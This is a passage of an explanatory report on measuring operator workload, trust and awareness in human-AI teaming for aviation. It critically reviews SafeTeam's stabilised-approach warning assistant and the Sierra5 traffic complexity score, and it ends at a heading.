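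*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and performance, so good awareness does not guarantee good performance. The link between awareness and workload is less settled. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in an inspection task with unmanned vehicles. In Hart's survey, the correlation was positive in some studies, negative in others and absent in others. Researchers therefore cannot use a workload score as a substitute for measuring awareness, or an awareness score as a substitute for measuring workload.

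### Trust, fluency and the sense of agency

SafeTeam offers several trust questionnaires. The longest has 25 statements on perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. A six-item scale covers trust in a particular situation, and a single question answered from 0 to 100 can track trust during a task. Another six-item questionnaire, which operators fill in beforehand, measures how readily they trust machines in general. This helps researchers separate the assistant's effect on trust from the operators' existing attitudes.

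All these questionnaires measure how much operators trust the assistant, but the aim is calibrated trust, and to assess that, researchers also need to know how often the assistant is right. They need the same information to interpret the share of suggestions that operators accept. For example, if 80 of an assistant's 100 suggestions are right, one pilot might accept exactly those 80, while another also accepts 80, of which 16 are wrong. Both pilots have the same acceptance rate, but only the first pilot's trust is well calibrated.

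Researchers can also supplement the questionnaires with behavioural measures, such as how often operators take over from the assistant and how long they spend checking its advice. SafeTeam warns that workload and risk also affect these measures. A busy pilot may skip a check because they lack time, rather than because they trust the assistant.

Fluency means that two partners coordinate and adapt to each other smoothly, usually after practising together. SafeTeam measures it only with a questionnaire from research on robots, which includes parts on trust, learning and shared goals. Researchers have to reword some items for a software assistant. A short trial may also end before the operator and the assistant have got used to each other. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies, found that research has largely neglected how human-machine teams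 improve over the long term. Teamwork can also be fluent but unsafe, for example when the operator immediately accepts every suggestion.

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events. SafeTeam suggests asking the operator one question after a joint action: "Who produced the outcome of the joint action?" The operator answers on a scale from 1, "definitely the artificial partner", to 9, "definitely me". The researcher must word the question carefully, because pilots who remain responsible for the flight may think it is about their duties rather than their experience. The question also needs a specific joint action, so it does not work when the operator is only monitoring, which is when a loss of agency may matter most.

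Several scales in the catalogue assume a more independent partner than the assistants SafeTeam tested, which mostly fit EASA's Level 1. For assistants that are more like tools, SafeTeam recommends a seven-item questionnaire on how well the operator can control the result.

### Can the operator tell when the assistant is wrong?

SafeTeam defines accuracy as the percentage of events that the operator correctly identifies. This hit rate is easy to calculate but can mislead. An operator who rejects all advice catches every error the assistant makes but also discards all its correct advice. Signal detection theory therefore combines the hit rate with the false-alarm rate.

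For an operator who checks an assistant, the signal can be a piece of wrong advice. A hit means rejecting wrong advice, and a false alarm means rejecting correct advice. Suppose a controller rejects 80% of the wrong advice and 10% of the correct advice. The standard formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, where a proportion of 0.5 falls at zero. For this controller, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. So d′ = 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and c = −½ × (0.84 − 1.28), or about 0.2.

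The first number, d′, measures how well the controller can tell wrong advice from correct advice. Zero would mean guessing, and 2.1 is good but far from perfect. The second, c, measures whether the controller tends to accept or reject advice regardless of whether it is correct. A positive value means a tendency to accept it, in this case a slight one, a negative value means a tendency to reject it, and zero means neither.

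The two numbers can separate problems that look the same in the hit rate:

| Controller | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| After becoming reluctant to object | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| After losing track of the traffic | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 |

In each of the last two rows, the controller misses 40% of the errors. The reluctant controller can still recognise wrong advice but objects only when the evidence is strong, which fits complacency. Training or clearer information about the assistant's reliability might help. The controller who has lost track of the traffic mainly needs a better picture of the situation. If told to be more critical, this controller would catch more errors but also reject more good advice.

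A value of c above zero is not always a fault. If 50 out of 1,000 pieces of advice are wrong, the controller in the first row rejects 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 correct ones, so about 70% of the rejections are mistaken. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences. An unnecessary question to the assistant takes a few seconds, while an error that gets through could bring two aircraft too close together.

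These calculations require many errors by the assistant. If a trial includes only ten pieces of wrong advice, catching nine instead of eight raises d′ from 2.1 to 2.6, and catching all ten makes it infinite unless the researcher applies a correction. Researchers can make the assistant fail more often in the simulator than it would in service, but operators may then become more suspicious and more inclined to reject its advice. The formulas also assume that the evidence for right and wrong advice varies equally and follows normal curves, which may not be true of real traffic.

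### Eyes, heart and brain

Physiological measures run continuously and do not interrupt the operator with questions. An eye tracker records where the operator looks, for how long and in what order. It can show that a pilot never looked at the airspeed display, or that a controller checks the assistant's output less often after an hour. SafeTeam defines a fixation as a gaze that stays relatively still for at least 100 milliseconds, long enough to take in information.

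Eye tracking doesn't show whether pilots or controllers understand what they are looking at. A long fixation may mean that the information is important or confusing. Pupil size changes with workload and trust, but also with light, so researchers have to keep the lighting stable. The two eye-tracking methods SafeTeam lists also take a lot of time.

The time between heartbeats varies, and it often varies less during mental effort or stress. Researchers can compare this variability with its level at rest, but they cannot use it to identify which part of the task was demanding. Sweating, which changes how well the skin conducts electricity, has the same limitation, and the arousal it reflects might come from stress, engagement or surprise.

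Researchers can measure the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or changes in its blood oxygen with near-infrared light. Both can indicate mental workload, and EEG can also indicate fatigue and vigilance. Neither can show whether the pilot has understood the autopilot's current mode. SafeTeam describes these methods but leaves them, along with heart rate, out of its 32 measures, which makes sense given its intended users.

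The evidence on situation awareness is weak too. Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed the field in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* because it was unclear which physiological measures respond to changes in awareness. According to SafeTeam, such measurements are rarely useful on their own.

### When the sources disagree

Operators' reports can disagree with measures of their performance even when both are accurate. A controller can keep traffic safely separated by working harder, so performance stays the same while workload rises. Monitoring can also be tiring when little seems to be happening, because the operator has to stay alert. Performance can also affect the reports, since people who have just done badly may rate the task as harder. The NASA-TLX includes a rating of the operator's own performance, so it is not fully independent of how well the operator did.

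People also do not always prefer what helps them most. SafeTeam cites research by Toshiyuki Inagaki and colleagues in which drivers preferred collision warnings to automatic control, although they performed better with automatic control. Choosing between the two systems by acceptance scores alone would have favoured the less effective one. Social pressure can make such scores even less reliable if pilots have to rate an assistant in front of the people who built it.

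Some problems show up only when researchers ask pilots what they are thinking. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler had pilots fly simulated approaches and asked them this at set moments. When the pilots had nothing to do with the system, their minds wandered more if there was more automation. They could have used that time to plan the flight but spent it on unrelated thoughts, which a recording of the flight path would not have shown.

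Combining sources this way is called triangulation. If pilots land just as accurately with an assistant but report more mental demand and look at its display constantly, the display is a plausible source of the extra work. If they report high awareness but answer SAGAT questions badly, their confidence is itself a concern. An interview after the flight can help explain the mismatch.

Triangulation works only if the measures have different weaknesses. If a pilot fills in three questionnaires after the same flight, all the answers depend on the same memory and mood. SafeTeam warns that several of its scales for trust, usability and control overlap, and that some very different measures respond to the same mixture of causes. For example, pupil size and SafeTeam's questionnaire on trust in explanations both change with trust and with workload, so agreement between them does not show whether trust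 or workload changed.

Adding measures also makes chance findings more likely. If the assistant had no effect on any of the 32 measures and researchers tested each at the usual 5% threshold, they would still have about an 80% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference (assuming the measures were independent). They should choose one or two main outcomes before the trial and treat results on the rest as tentative.

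### Designing a fair trial

Even a good measure is hard to interpret without a comparison. A control condition provides one by having operators do the same task without the assistant, or with the system they use now. SafeTeam's rule is that the two conditions should differ only in what the researchers want to test. If pilots get an extra briefing on unstable approaches along with the new assistant, the briefing might explain any improvement.

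It is often best for each pilot to fly both with and without the assistant, because pilots differ so much. But if everyone flies without the assistant first, practice could make the assistant look better than it is, and fatigue could make it look worse. Researchers counterbalance the order by having half the pilots start with the assistant and half without it. They should also swap the scenarios between the two conditions, so that neither condition gets all the easier ones.

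Counterbalancing does not remove every effect of order. A pilot who has learned from the assistant to watch the descent rate may keep doing so after it is switched off, which would make the two conditions look more alike. Hart notes that doing a very different task just beforehand can also affect NASA-TLX workload ratings. Researchers can look for such effects by comparing pilots who started with the assistant to those who started without it.

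The number of participants needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect and how much it varies from pilot to pilot. If each pilot flies in both conditions and the average change is half the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the pilots' individual changes, researchers need about 34 pilots for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% threshold. For a change of 0.8 standard deviations, they need about 15. Tests of the recent cockpit assistants described earlier used three to eight pilots, enough to find obvious problems but not to rule out moderate ones. Having the same few pilots fly more landings makes each pilot's average more precise, but it does not show how other pilots would react.

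How pilots respond to surprises is the hardest thing to test, because a pilot who has met an unexpected failure once will be ready for it the next time, so researchers have to compare two separate groups. They need about 64 pilots in each group, or 128 in total, to detect with the same certainty a difference of half the standard deviation between pilots.

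## An assistant that warns of unstable landing approaches

The Stabilized Approach Digital Assistant warns airline pilots that a landing approach is likely to become unstable, while there is still a little time to act. The SafeTeam project built it around an existing machine learning model and tested it with five airline pilots in a simulator in Munich, using several of the questionnaires described above. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025), in *Human-machine collaboration in destabilised approaches*, conclude that the results support the claim that the assistant improves safety, especially by getting pilots to break off unstable approaches. The data support this claim less strongly than the paper suggests, mainly because the assistant missed seven of the eight unstable approaches in the trial.

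### Stabilised approaches and go-arounds

On a stabilised approach, the aircraft is on the correct path, at the correct speed and set up for landing, so the pilot makes only small corrections. The aircraft must reach this state by a fixed height, called the gate. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, calls for an immediate go-around if an approach is unstable below 1,000 feet in instrument conditions, such as cloud, or below 500 feet in clear weather. On a normal descent, an aircraft passes 1,000 feet about three nautical miles from the runway.

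Aircraft that come in high and fast may run off the runway, and those that come in low and slow may hit the ground before they reach it. According to the Foundation's figures cited by Beller and colleagues, unstable approaches were a causal factor in 66% of 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing between 1984 and 1997.

Crews seldom follow the go-around rule. SafeTeam's *Human Factors Design Principles for a Stabilised Approach Digital Assistant* (2023) cites an analysis of 79,766 approaches, of which 3.9% were unstable. In 97% of the unstable approaches, the crew did not go around. Werfelman's *Unstable* (2019) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board issued a safety alert that year urging pilots to comply with the procedures. Some crews may have a reason to continue. For example, many pilots regard an approach as under control if a gust briefly pushes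 the speed over the limit.

Each airline sets its own limits. In the Munich trial, an approach was stable only if it met all of these conditions from 1,000 feet down:

- The speed was between 5 knots below and 10 knots above the reference speed for landing.
- The aircraft was on the correct path, within one mark (a "dot") on the scale that shows how far it has strayed from the runway's radio guidance.
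- It was descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute.
- The landing gear and flaps were in position for landing, with suitable engine power.
- The pilot needed only minor changes of heading and pitch, and had completed all briefings and checklists.

Other definitions are looser. The Foundation allows up to 20 knots above the reference speed. EASA's Data4Safety programme counts an approach as unstable above 500 feet only if it breaks three criteria.

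Some aircraft already have automatic warnings. Honeywell's SmartLanding system announces that an aircraft is too high, too fast or wrongly configured between 950 and 450 feet, and calls "Unstable" if the problem continues below that. Both warnings come after the aircraft has passed the 1,000-foot gate. SafeTeam wanted to warn pilots before they reached the gate.

### How the assistant works

The model is a classifier from an earlier European project, SafeClouds.eu, that sorts approaches into stable and unstable. It learned from flight recordings of Airbus A320-family aircraft and from airport weather reports. For each approach, it uses about 600 numbers covering speed, height, flap position, wind, pitch and roll, taken every half nautical mile between nine and four miles from the runway. It combines many decision trees to estimate the probability that the approach will be stable.

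It makes this estimate four nautical miles from the runway. If the probability is too low, the word STABILIZE appears in yellow on the primary flight display, the screen pilots watch most closely during an approach. In the training data, instability typically began about three miles out, so a warning at four miles comes roughly 30 seconds before that point.

The warning should prevent an unstable approach if the pilot can still slow down or correct the path in time. Otherwise, it should prepare the pilot to go around at the gate. SafeTeam places the assistant at EASA's Level 1B, decision support. The assistant does not identify the problem or fly the aircraft.

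### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of alerts that are right, and recall is the share of unstable approaches that trigger an alert. In the original test, the model had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.53. If 50 out of 1,000 approaches were unstable, about the rate in the SafeClouds.eu data, the model would give about 31 alerts, of which 26 would be right and 5 false. It would miss the other 24 unstable approaches.

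The percentage of all approaches that a model classifies correctly is much less informative, because unstable approaches are rare. A program that never gave an alert would be right 95% of the time.

Developers can raise recall by giving alerts on weaker evidence, but this usually lowers precision. In SafeTeam's workshops, airlines mainly wanted to avoid missed cases, while pilots mainly wanted to avoid false alarms. One proposed solution was to let users adjust the alert threshold. SafeClouds.eu also produced a neural network with a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.77. These figures are not directly comparable with those of models that predict at a fixed point, because the network made predictions throughout the approach.

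Some of the neural network's false alarms may have been correct predictions. If a pilot notices the excess speed after the prediction and slows down, the approach ends up stable and the prediction counts as wrong. This problem gets worse once pilots can see the alerts, because every alert that prevents an unstable approach counts as a false alarm. Developers therefore need to measure precision and recall on approaches where the display is off.

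### Recall on a different aircraft

The Munich simulator reproduces a Dornier 728, a regional jet that is shorter and lighter than an A320. Before the trial, the researchers checked whether the model would still work for this aircraft. They had the simulator's autopilot refly 88 unstable approaches from an airline whose flights were not in the training data, and the model flagged 21.

| Setting | Unstable approaches flagged | Recall | 95% interval |
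|---|---|---|---|
| Original test on A320 recordings | – | 53% | – |
| Another airline's approaches, re-flown with a simulated Dornier 728 | 21 of 88 | 24% | 15–34% |
| Pilot trial, after recalibration | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 0.3–53% |

After this test, the researchers added 8 knots to the airspeed they fed into the model, because the Dornier lands more slowly than an A320. They also set STABILIZE to appear whenever the estimated probability of a stable approach fell below 95%. This threshold should catch more unstable approaches but also cause more false alarms. Beller and colleagues don't report repeating the 88-approach test with the new settings, so the pilot trial is the only published evidence on whether the changes helped.

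The model gave every trial approach a probability of being stable between 0.942 and 0.993, although a third of the approaches were unstable. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have given no alerts.

One in eight is still a very imprecise estimate of recall. A model with a true recall of 24% would flag at most one of eight unstable approaches about 39% of the time, so the trial does not show that recall fell further after the re-flown approaches. A model with a true recall of 53% would do this poorly only about 2% of the time. These calculations treat the eight approaches as independent, but only a few pilots flew them, so the real uncertainty is greater. The decline from 53% to 24% is based on far more data.

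Beller and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether that decline came from the airline, the airports or the simulated aircraft, because the test changed all three. They could have narrowed down the cause by also running the model on the original recordings of the same 88 flights. If recall had been 53% on the recordings and 24% in the simulator, the simulated aircraft would have been the likely cause.

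Differing definitions of "unstable" may also have contributed. SafeClouds.eu labelled its training data with a limit of 15 knots above the approach speed between 1,000 and 500 feet, whereas the Munich trial allowed only 10. Seven of the eight unstable approaches in the trial were too fast, so some of them might have counted as stable under the SafeClouds.eu limit.

Others may have become unstable too late for a prediction at four miles. Five approaches strayed from the correct descent path, mostly close to the runway. In some scenarios, the controller told the pilot to hold 150 knots until four miles out. The Dornier's approach speed was 127 knots, so the pilot then had about a mile to lose at least 13 knots. The speed at four miles would be much the same whether or not the pilot then slowed down in time. To find out how many of the eight the model could have predicted, researchers would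 need the height at which each first became unstable, which EASA calls the destabilisation height.

Another possible cause is that the model learned patterns specific to its training data. Its most influential input was the air pressure at the destination airport, which has no obvious direct effect on whether a pilot gets the speed right. Pressure may stand in for the weather, the season or a particular airport. A pattern like this can be useful in one set of flights but misleading in another. Adding 8 knots to the airspeed does not correct this.

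### The trial in Munich

The simulator's cockpit resembles that of an A320, but it does not move and lacks some familiar equipment, such as a flight management system. A researcher sat in the other pilot's seat and helped with flaps and autopilot settings. Each pilot was to fly six approaches to Munich airport, three with the assistant and three without it, at three levels of difficulty:

- Standard: the aircraft started lined up with the runway, and the controller made no special demands.
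- Base: the controller told the pilot to keep to 150 knots until four miles from the runway.
- Short: the controller offered a shortcut that brought the aircraft onto its final path only about six miles out.

Wind made the approaches harder. A computer randomized their order, except that each pilot flew the three assisted approaches together, in either the first or the second half of the session. The pilots knew when the assistant was on. They rated the base and short approaches as somewhat harder than the standard ones (about 4.4 out of 7, against 3.2), but the difference was not statistically significant. All of them said they encountered situations like the short approach at work at least occasionally.

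Five pilots from three airlines took part, but the results cover only 24 approaches, as many as four pilots would fly. Beller and colleagues do not explain the gap. The model analysed all 24, including those where the display was off:

| | Unstable approach | Stable approach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| No alert | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Total | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Seven of the unstable approaches were too fast, and some of these had other faults as well, such as late flaps. The eighth was only off the descent path. Pilots went around on one of the eight and continued the other seven. The model gave two alerts, one of them false, so its precision was 50%. It classified 16 approaches correctly, the same number as if it had never given an alert.

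Pilots also rated the stability of each approach themselves. Their ratings agreed only weakly with the model's estimates, with a correlation of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement (p = 0.098). Switching the assistant on made no detectable difference to the agreement. The published statistics for the correlation imply 26 data points, two more than the number of approaches, so the result needs checking.

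### Awareness, workload and usability

After each approach, the pilots rated their situation awareness on three scales from 1 to 11. The average was 9.56 with the assistant and 8.19 without it (p = 0.013). This was the assistant's only significant effect in the trial, and it is hard to explain. The assistant gave two alerts, so in at least 10 of the 12 assisted approaches the pilot saw no message. The difference was also largest on the standard approaches (9.92 with the assistant and 8.00 without it), where a pilot should need the least help.

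Beller and colleagues suggest that even a crude cue may draw pilots' attention to possible deviations or reinforce their own assessment. That could explain the approaches with an alert, but not the ten or more without one.

The pilots may instead have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the approach was going well, and so felt more certain that they understood the situation. That confidence would be misplaced, because the model gave no alert on seven of the eight unstable approaches. The higher ratings could then be an early sign of complacency rather than a benefit.

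Knowing the assistant was on could also have made the pilots watch their instruments more carefully. Or they may have given higher ratings because they knew what the researchers hoped to find.

Practice alone could also have raised the pilots' ratings if most of them used the assistant in the second half. When a random draw decides whether each pilot starts with or without the assistant, four pilots have only a 6 in 16 chance of splitting evenly. Beller and colleagues do not report how the draw turned out.

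Chance is a less convincing explanation. Before the trial, the researchers had chosen awareness as one of three hypotheses to test, and the result would still be statistically significant after a correction for three tests. However, their analysis assumed that the assistant changed every pilot's rating by the same amount. They had little alternative with only four pilots, but the result is therefore weak evidence about other pilots. Many of the scores were close to the top of the scale, which makes differences harder to interpret. The trial also had no SAGAT-style test, so the pilots may have become more confident without becoming more aware.

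Workload averaged 7.85 out of 20 with the assistant and 6.51 without it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.142), but there are too few data to support Beller and colleagues' conclusion that the assistant seems "workload-neutral". Six of the 24 questionnaires were incomplete, and the other 18 are compatible with the assistant doing anything from lowering workload by about half a point to raising it by about three points. On the short approaches, workload was slightly lower with the assistant (7.97 against 8.21), but the difference is too small to mean much.

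Three pilots gave complete answers to the usability questionnaire. They scored the assistant 65, 77.5 and 85 on the System Usability Scale, an average of 75.8, which counts as good. But at least one of them never saw an alert during the six recorded approaches and had to judge the assistant largely on how it was supposed to work.

### What the pilots said about the alerts

The interviews are more useful for improving the design. The researchers used ChatGPT to help sort the transcripts into themes and checked the results by hand. All the published quotations come from two pilots, so it is hard to tell how widely the other interviewees shared these views.

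Both pilots liked the position of the message but thought four miles was too late. One said the prediction was "more like a preparation for go-around", and the other wanted it at six miles, with about 1,000 feet of height left in which to change something. This conflicts with the results of SafeTeam's earlier workshops, which informed the choice of four miles. Pilots may not have realised how little time four miles left them until they had to fly the approach.

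They also found the message "STABILIZE" too vague, because it does not indicate whether to check the speed, the descent path or the flaps. One pilot estimated that finding out takes three more seconds. Pilots in the 2023 workshops had asked for the assistant to show what was causing the problem, but the project team decided against it.

Adding the reasons may be difficult. The model can already list the five inputs that most influenced a prediction, but in one example from Beller and colleagues, the first is air pressure and the fifth is the date, neither of which a pilot can correct. Developers would have to translate the prediction into something like "speed high" and check that speed was the problem.

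A nuisance alert is a warning that gives the pilot nothing to fix. One of the pilots described checking the instruments after such an alert and finding nothing wrong. This pilot warned that the search could let another value drift out of limits during a busy approach. A correct alert could also do harm if it comes late and leads the pilot to think "I can still make it" and delay going around.

Nuisance alerts would probably make up a larger share of alerts in airline service than in the trial. A third of the trial approaches were unstable, compared with about one in twenty in the SafeClouds.eu data. Suppose the model performed as it did in Munich, flagging one in eight unstable approaches and one in sixteen stable ones. In 1,000 ordinary approaches, 50 of them unstable, it would give about 6 correct alerts and 59 nuisance alerts. Each rate rests on a single alert, so this is an illustration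 rather than a forecast. An assistant whose alerts are right half the time in a simulator could be wrong nine times out of ten in service, and pilots would soon learn to ignore it.

### Did the assistant help pilots go around?

The only evidence that the assistant improves go-around decisions comes from one approach and from opinions given in the interviews. The pilot who went around wrote afterwards that they were already making the decision, but that the assistant "helped to [ensure] and execute the go-around".

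The display was almost certainly on during this approach, although Beller and colleagues never state this. The questionnaire asked about the assistant only after approaches flown with it, and the pilot's comment would make little sense if the display had been off. The model's flag does not prove that the pilot saw a message, because the model analysed every approach, with or without the display.

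Only one of the eight unstable approaches triggered an alert, and it was also the only one that ended in a go-around. Even if the alert had no effect, a single go-around would fall on the flagged approach by chance one time in eight. Pilots are also more likely to go around without any help when an approach is bad enough to trigger the alert, and this pilot was already leaning that way. Beller and colleagues do not say how many of the other seven approaches the pilots flew with the assistant on, so readers cannot compare go-around rates with and without it.

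The interviewed pilots thought a warning could make it easier to justify abandoning a landing. This is plausible, because a crew under pressure to land may welcome an outside reason not to, but it is still a prediction of how pilots would behave. Another possibility that came up in the interviews is that a late alert would encourage crews to continue.

In the abstract, Beller and colleagues write that the results "substantiate" the assistant's safety benefit, especially for go-around compliance, but in the discussion they write that there were too few cases for a quantitative analysis and that the data allow no firm conclusions about go-around rates. The account in the discussion is correct. They also acknowledge that the assistant does not fully prevent unstable approaches when the aircraft is too fast, which was the problem in seven of the eight cases.

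### Changes for the next version

Beller and colleagues describe the assistant as a research prototype and say that a large trial would have been premature. They want more simulator tests, and they propose several changes:

- Give the warning earlier, for example at six miles or when the aircraft lines up with the runway.
- Retrain the model to recognise approaches that the pilot can still save, using information such as the aircraft's energy and drag.
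- Let pilots choose whether to see which value is causing the problem.
- Use the predictions after the flight, to show pilots what to practise.

An earlier warning will probably be less accurate. In a study by Wang of landings at Newark airport, which SafeTeam reviewed, a model's recall was 76% at three miles from the runway, 64% at six and 46% at ten. SafeTeam has doubts about the study, partly because it classed nearly half of all approaches as unstable, but another model in the review also did worse the further ahead it predicted. Beller and colleagues accept that an earlier warning may mean lower precision. It would give pilots more time to respond, but also more nuisance alerts.

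Retraining the model on approaches that pilots can still save makes sense, because pilots already recognise many of the obvious cases. It also requires new labels, because flight recordings show whether an approach became unstable but not whether a different action at six miles would have prevented it. Developers would have to estimate that accurately from the physics of each aircraft type.

Beller and colleagues say that the trial raised the assistant from technology readiness level 4 (validated in a laboratory) to level 6 (demonstrated in a relevant environment). That is fair as a description of the engineering, since the model ran in real time and its message appeared in a working cockpit, but reaching level 6 does not mean that the predictions were good enough to use. CORDIS lists no later trial of the assistant among the project's results.

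Researchers could measure the model's accuracy more efficiently with recorded flights than by repeating the Munich trial with more pilots. They would need about 100 unstable approaches to measure recall to within ten percentage points. The trial produced two per pilot, so repeating it would require about 50 pilots. Recorded flights could supply those approaches without any new pilots, and would also show whether the model works for a new airline or aircraft before anyone sees an alert.

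Measuring the effect on go-arounds requires pilots but not an accurate model. Researchers could script the alerts so that every pilot sees several correct and several false ones. They could then compare how often pilots go around on equally unstable approaches when the assistant gives a correct alert, when it is on but gives no alert, and when it is off. If pilots continued the approach more often with the assistant on but giving no alert than with it off, the assistant would be making the unstable approaches it misses more dangerous.

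## A traffic complexity measure for air traffic control

SafeTeam's en-route assistant, Sierra5, helps the supervisor of a control centre divide airspace among the controllers on duty by scoring how hard each part will be to control over the next hour. In two small online exercises, which did not measure workload, controllers' opinions of recorded traffic closely matched the scores, and supervisors changed some of their decisions after seeing the scores.

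### Sectors and the supervisor

En-route airspace, where aircraft mostly cruise between airports, consists of three-dimensional blocks called sectors. Two controllers usually share a sector. The executive controller talks to the pilots and keeps aircraft apart, normally by at least 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The planner coordinates with neighbouring sectors and looks for conflicts further ahead.

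The shift supervisor usually makes the final decision on splitting and merging sectors, according to SKYbrary's *The ATC Shift Supervisor*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of aviation safety. SafeTeam's *Human factors design principles for an en-route digital assistant* (2023) describes how the supervisor starts the shift with a plan from the operational manager and adjusts it as traffic changes or controllers call in sick. Merging two quiet sectors frees controllers to open another where traffic is heavier. If there are too few controllers for the traffic, the supervisor can restrict the flow into a sector, which delays flights.

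SKYbrary's *ATM Sector Management* lists typical reasons to open a sector, such as expected traffic above 90% of capacity, more than 20 aircraft on the radio frequency at once, or storms. Splitting a sector in two does not double its capacity. SKYbrary's *Sectorisation* explains that the combined capacity depends on factors such as traffic direction and coordination between sectors.

European supervisors base these decisions largely on forecasts from the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol of how many flights will enter a sector each hour and how many will be in it each minute. Neither forecast shows whether the flights' paths cross. A sector full of aircraft on separate routes can be easy to control, while a few aircraft converging at the same height need constant attention. Hernández (2024), in *SafeTeam's Approach to Managing Air Traffic Complexity*, adds that counts are becoming less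 informative as more flights take direct routes instead of fixed airways.

Researchers agree that the number of aircraft matters most to traffic complexity but is not enough on its own to measure it, according to SafeTeam's *Human-machine collaboration in en-route operations* (2025). They do not agree on what complexity is. *From Single Aircraft to Communities* (Isufaj, Omeri and colleagues, 2022) says that competing measures exist because the layers of air traffic management have different objectives.

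### How Sierra5 calculates its score

Sierra5 runs on Victor5, a cloud platform from the company DataBeacon that displays live traffic and predicts which aircraft will come close to each other. It uses the positions that aircraft broadcast, their flight plans, and winds estimated from the aircraft's own data. Quintana (2025), in *Development of a Conflict Detection System for Air Traffic Control*, describes the prediction method. For each pair of aircraft, Victor5 finds the time at which they will be closest:

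t = −(r · v) ÷ |v|²

Here r is the position of one aircraft relative to the other, and v is its relative velocity. Suppose one jet is flying east at 8 miles a minute. Another, at the same height, is 80 miles further east and 72 miles further south, flying north at the same speed. They will be closest in 9.5 minutes, at 5.7 miles apart. That separation is legal, but Victor5 flags any pair that will pass within 9 miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, because controllers start to watch such pairs more closely. To save computing time, Victor5 compares only aircraft in nearby cells of a hexagonal grid.

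Sierra5 sorts flights into three groups. Flights in potential conflict create the most work. Non-conflicting flights, which should cross the sector without instructions, create the least. All others fall in between.

Quintana says DataBeacon chose fixed rules over machine learning to guarantee that it detects every conflict. That guarantee can hold only if aircraft follow their predicted paths. An early version assumed aircraft fly in straight lines, so it missed some conflicts between aircraft converging at a waypoint. Adding flight plans corrected this and cut false alarms by 30%. The method is meant for predictions 10 to 20 minutes ahead, but Sierra5 needs them up to an hour ahead. SafeTeam reports no accuracy figures for the later part of that hour.

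Total traffic and potential conflicts each make up 40% of the score, and non-conflicting traffic makes up 20%. SafeTeam based these weights on advice from experienced controllers. Its 19 published example scores, on a scale up to 10, fit this formula:

score = 4 × (T ÷ C) + 4 × ∛(P ÷ T) + 2 × (1 − N ÷ T)

T is the number of flights, C is the sector's declared capacity for the same period, P is the number of flights in potential conflict and N is the number of non-conflicting flights. T ÷ C is capped at 1. The current version of Sierra5 uses a scale from 1 to 5.

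Sierra5 repeats the calculation for each 20-minute period of the next hour. The supervisor sees a web page that compares possible ways of dividing the airspace, with a column for each period and sector. The height of the column shows the number of flights, with non-conflicting ones in green, and a dotted line marks the capacity. The number of potential conflicts is at the top, next to a coloured segment for the score. For example, a supervisor with enough staff for two sectors might choose between two altitudes at which to divide a block of airspace. If one option has a red segment in the first 20 minutes, the other probably balances the work better.

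Sierra5 does not recommend or carry out a division. Executive controllers do not use it, but managers can review past scores, along with records of how close aircraft came to each other and what instructions controllers gave.

### Two sectors with equal traffic

Before the two validation exercises, eight controllers watched 19 traffic scenarios and rated their complexity from 0 to 10. Two of these scenarios each have 60 flights and a capacity of 50, so a flight count would not distinguish between their sectors, but the score does.

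| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Flights in potential conflict | 30 | 0 |
| Non-conflicting flights | 10 | 40 |
| Other flights | 20 | 20 |
| Points for total traffic | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Points for potential conflicts | 4 × ∛0.5 = 3.17 | 0 |
| Points for non-conflicting traffic | 2 × (1 − 10/60) = 1.67 | 2 × (1 − 40/60) = 0.67 |
| Sierra5 score | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| Controllers' average rating | 9.4 | 3.8 |

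On the count alone, both sectors are over capacity and need splitting. The scores suggest that a supervisor with one spare pair of controllers should split Sector A.

The formula works less well in other cases. Another scenario had 50 flights instead of Sector A's 60, but the same number of potentially conflicting flights and the same number of non-conflicting ones. The controllers rated Sector A as harder (9.4 against 8.0), but its Sierra5 score is slightly lower (8.8 against 9.0). This is because the points for traffic stop rising at capacity, while the ten extra flights reduce the share in conflict. The score can therefore fall as flights are added to a sector already over capacity, which is a flaw in a measure meant to warn of overload.

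The cube root also makes the score very sensitive to the first conflict. If two of the "other" flights in Sector B were on converging paths, the sector's score would rise from 4.7 to 6.0. A second pair would add only 0.3. SafeTeam describes the effect of conflicts as "squared", but a squared effect would make each new conflict add more than the one before.

SafeTeam designed the formula to reproduce ratings like these, so a good match is not independent evidence. Across the 19 scenarios, the formula's scores correlate at about 0.87 with the controllers' average ratings. The number of flights in potential conflict alone correlates just as well, at about 0.90. For total flights, SafeTeam reports a correlation of 0.62, but the correlation calculated from its table of ratings is only about 0.2.

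That low figure makes the count look like a worse guide than it is, because the scenarios included unusual combinations such as 60 flights with no conflicts. SafeTeam later searched Austrian traffic records for cases in which only one of the three inputs changed and found none. One possible reason it gives is that the inputs depend on each other. If busy sectors usually have more conflicts too, the count is a better guide in practice than in the poll, and Sierra5 adds less.

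### Controllers' opinions of recorded traffic

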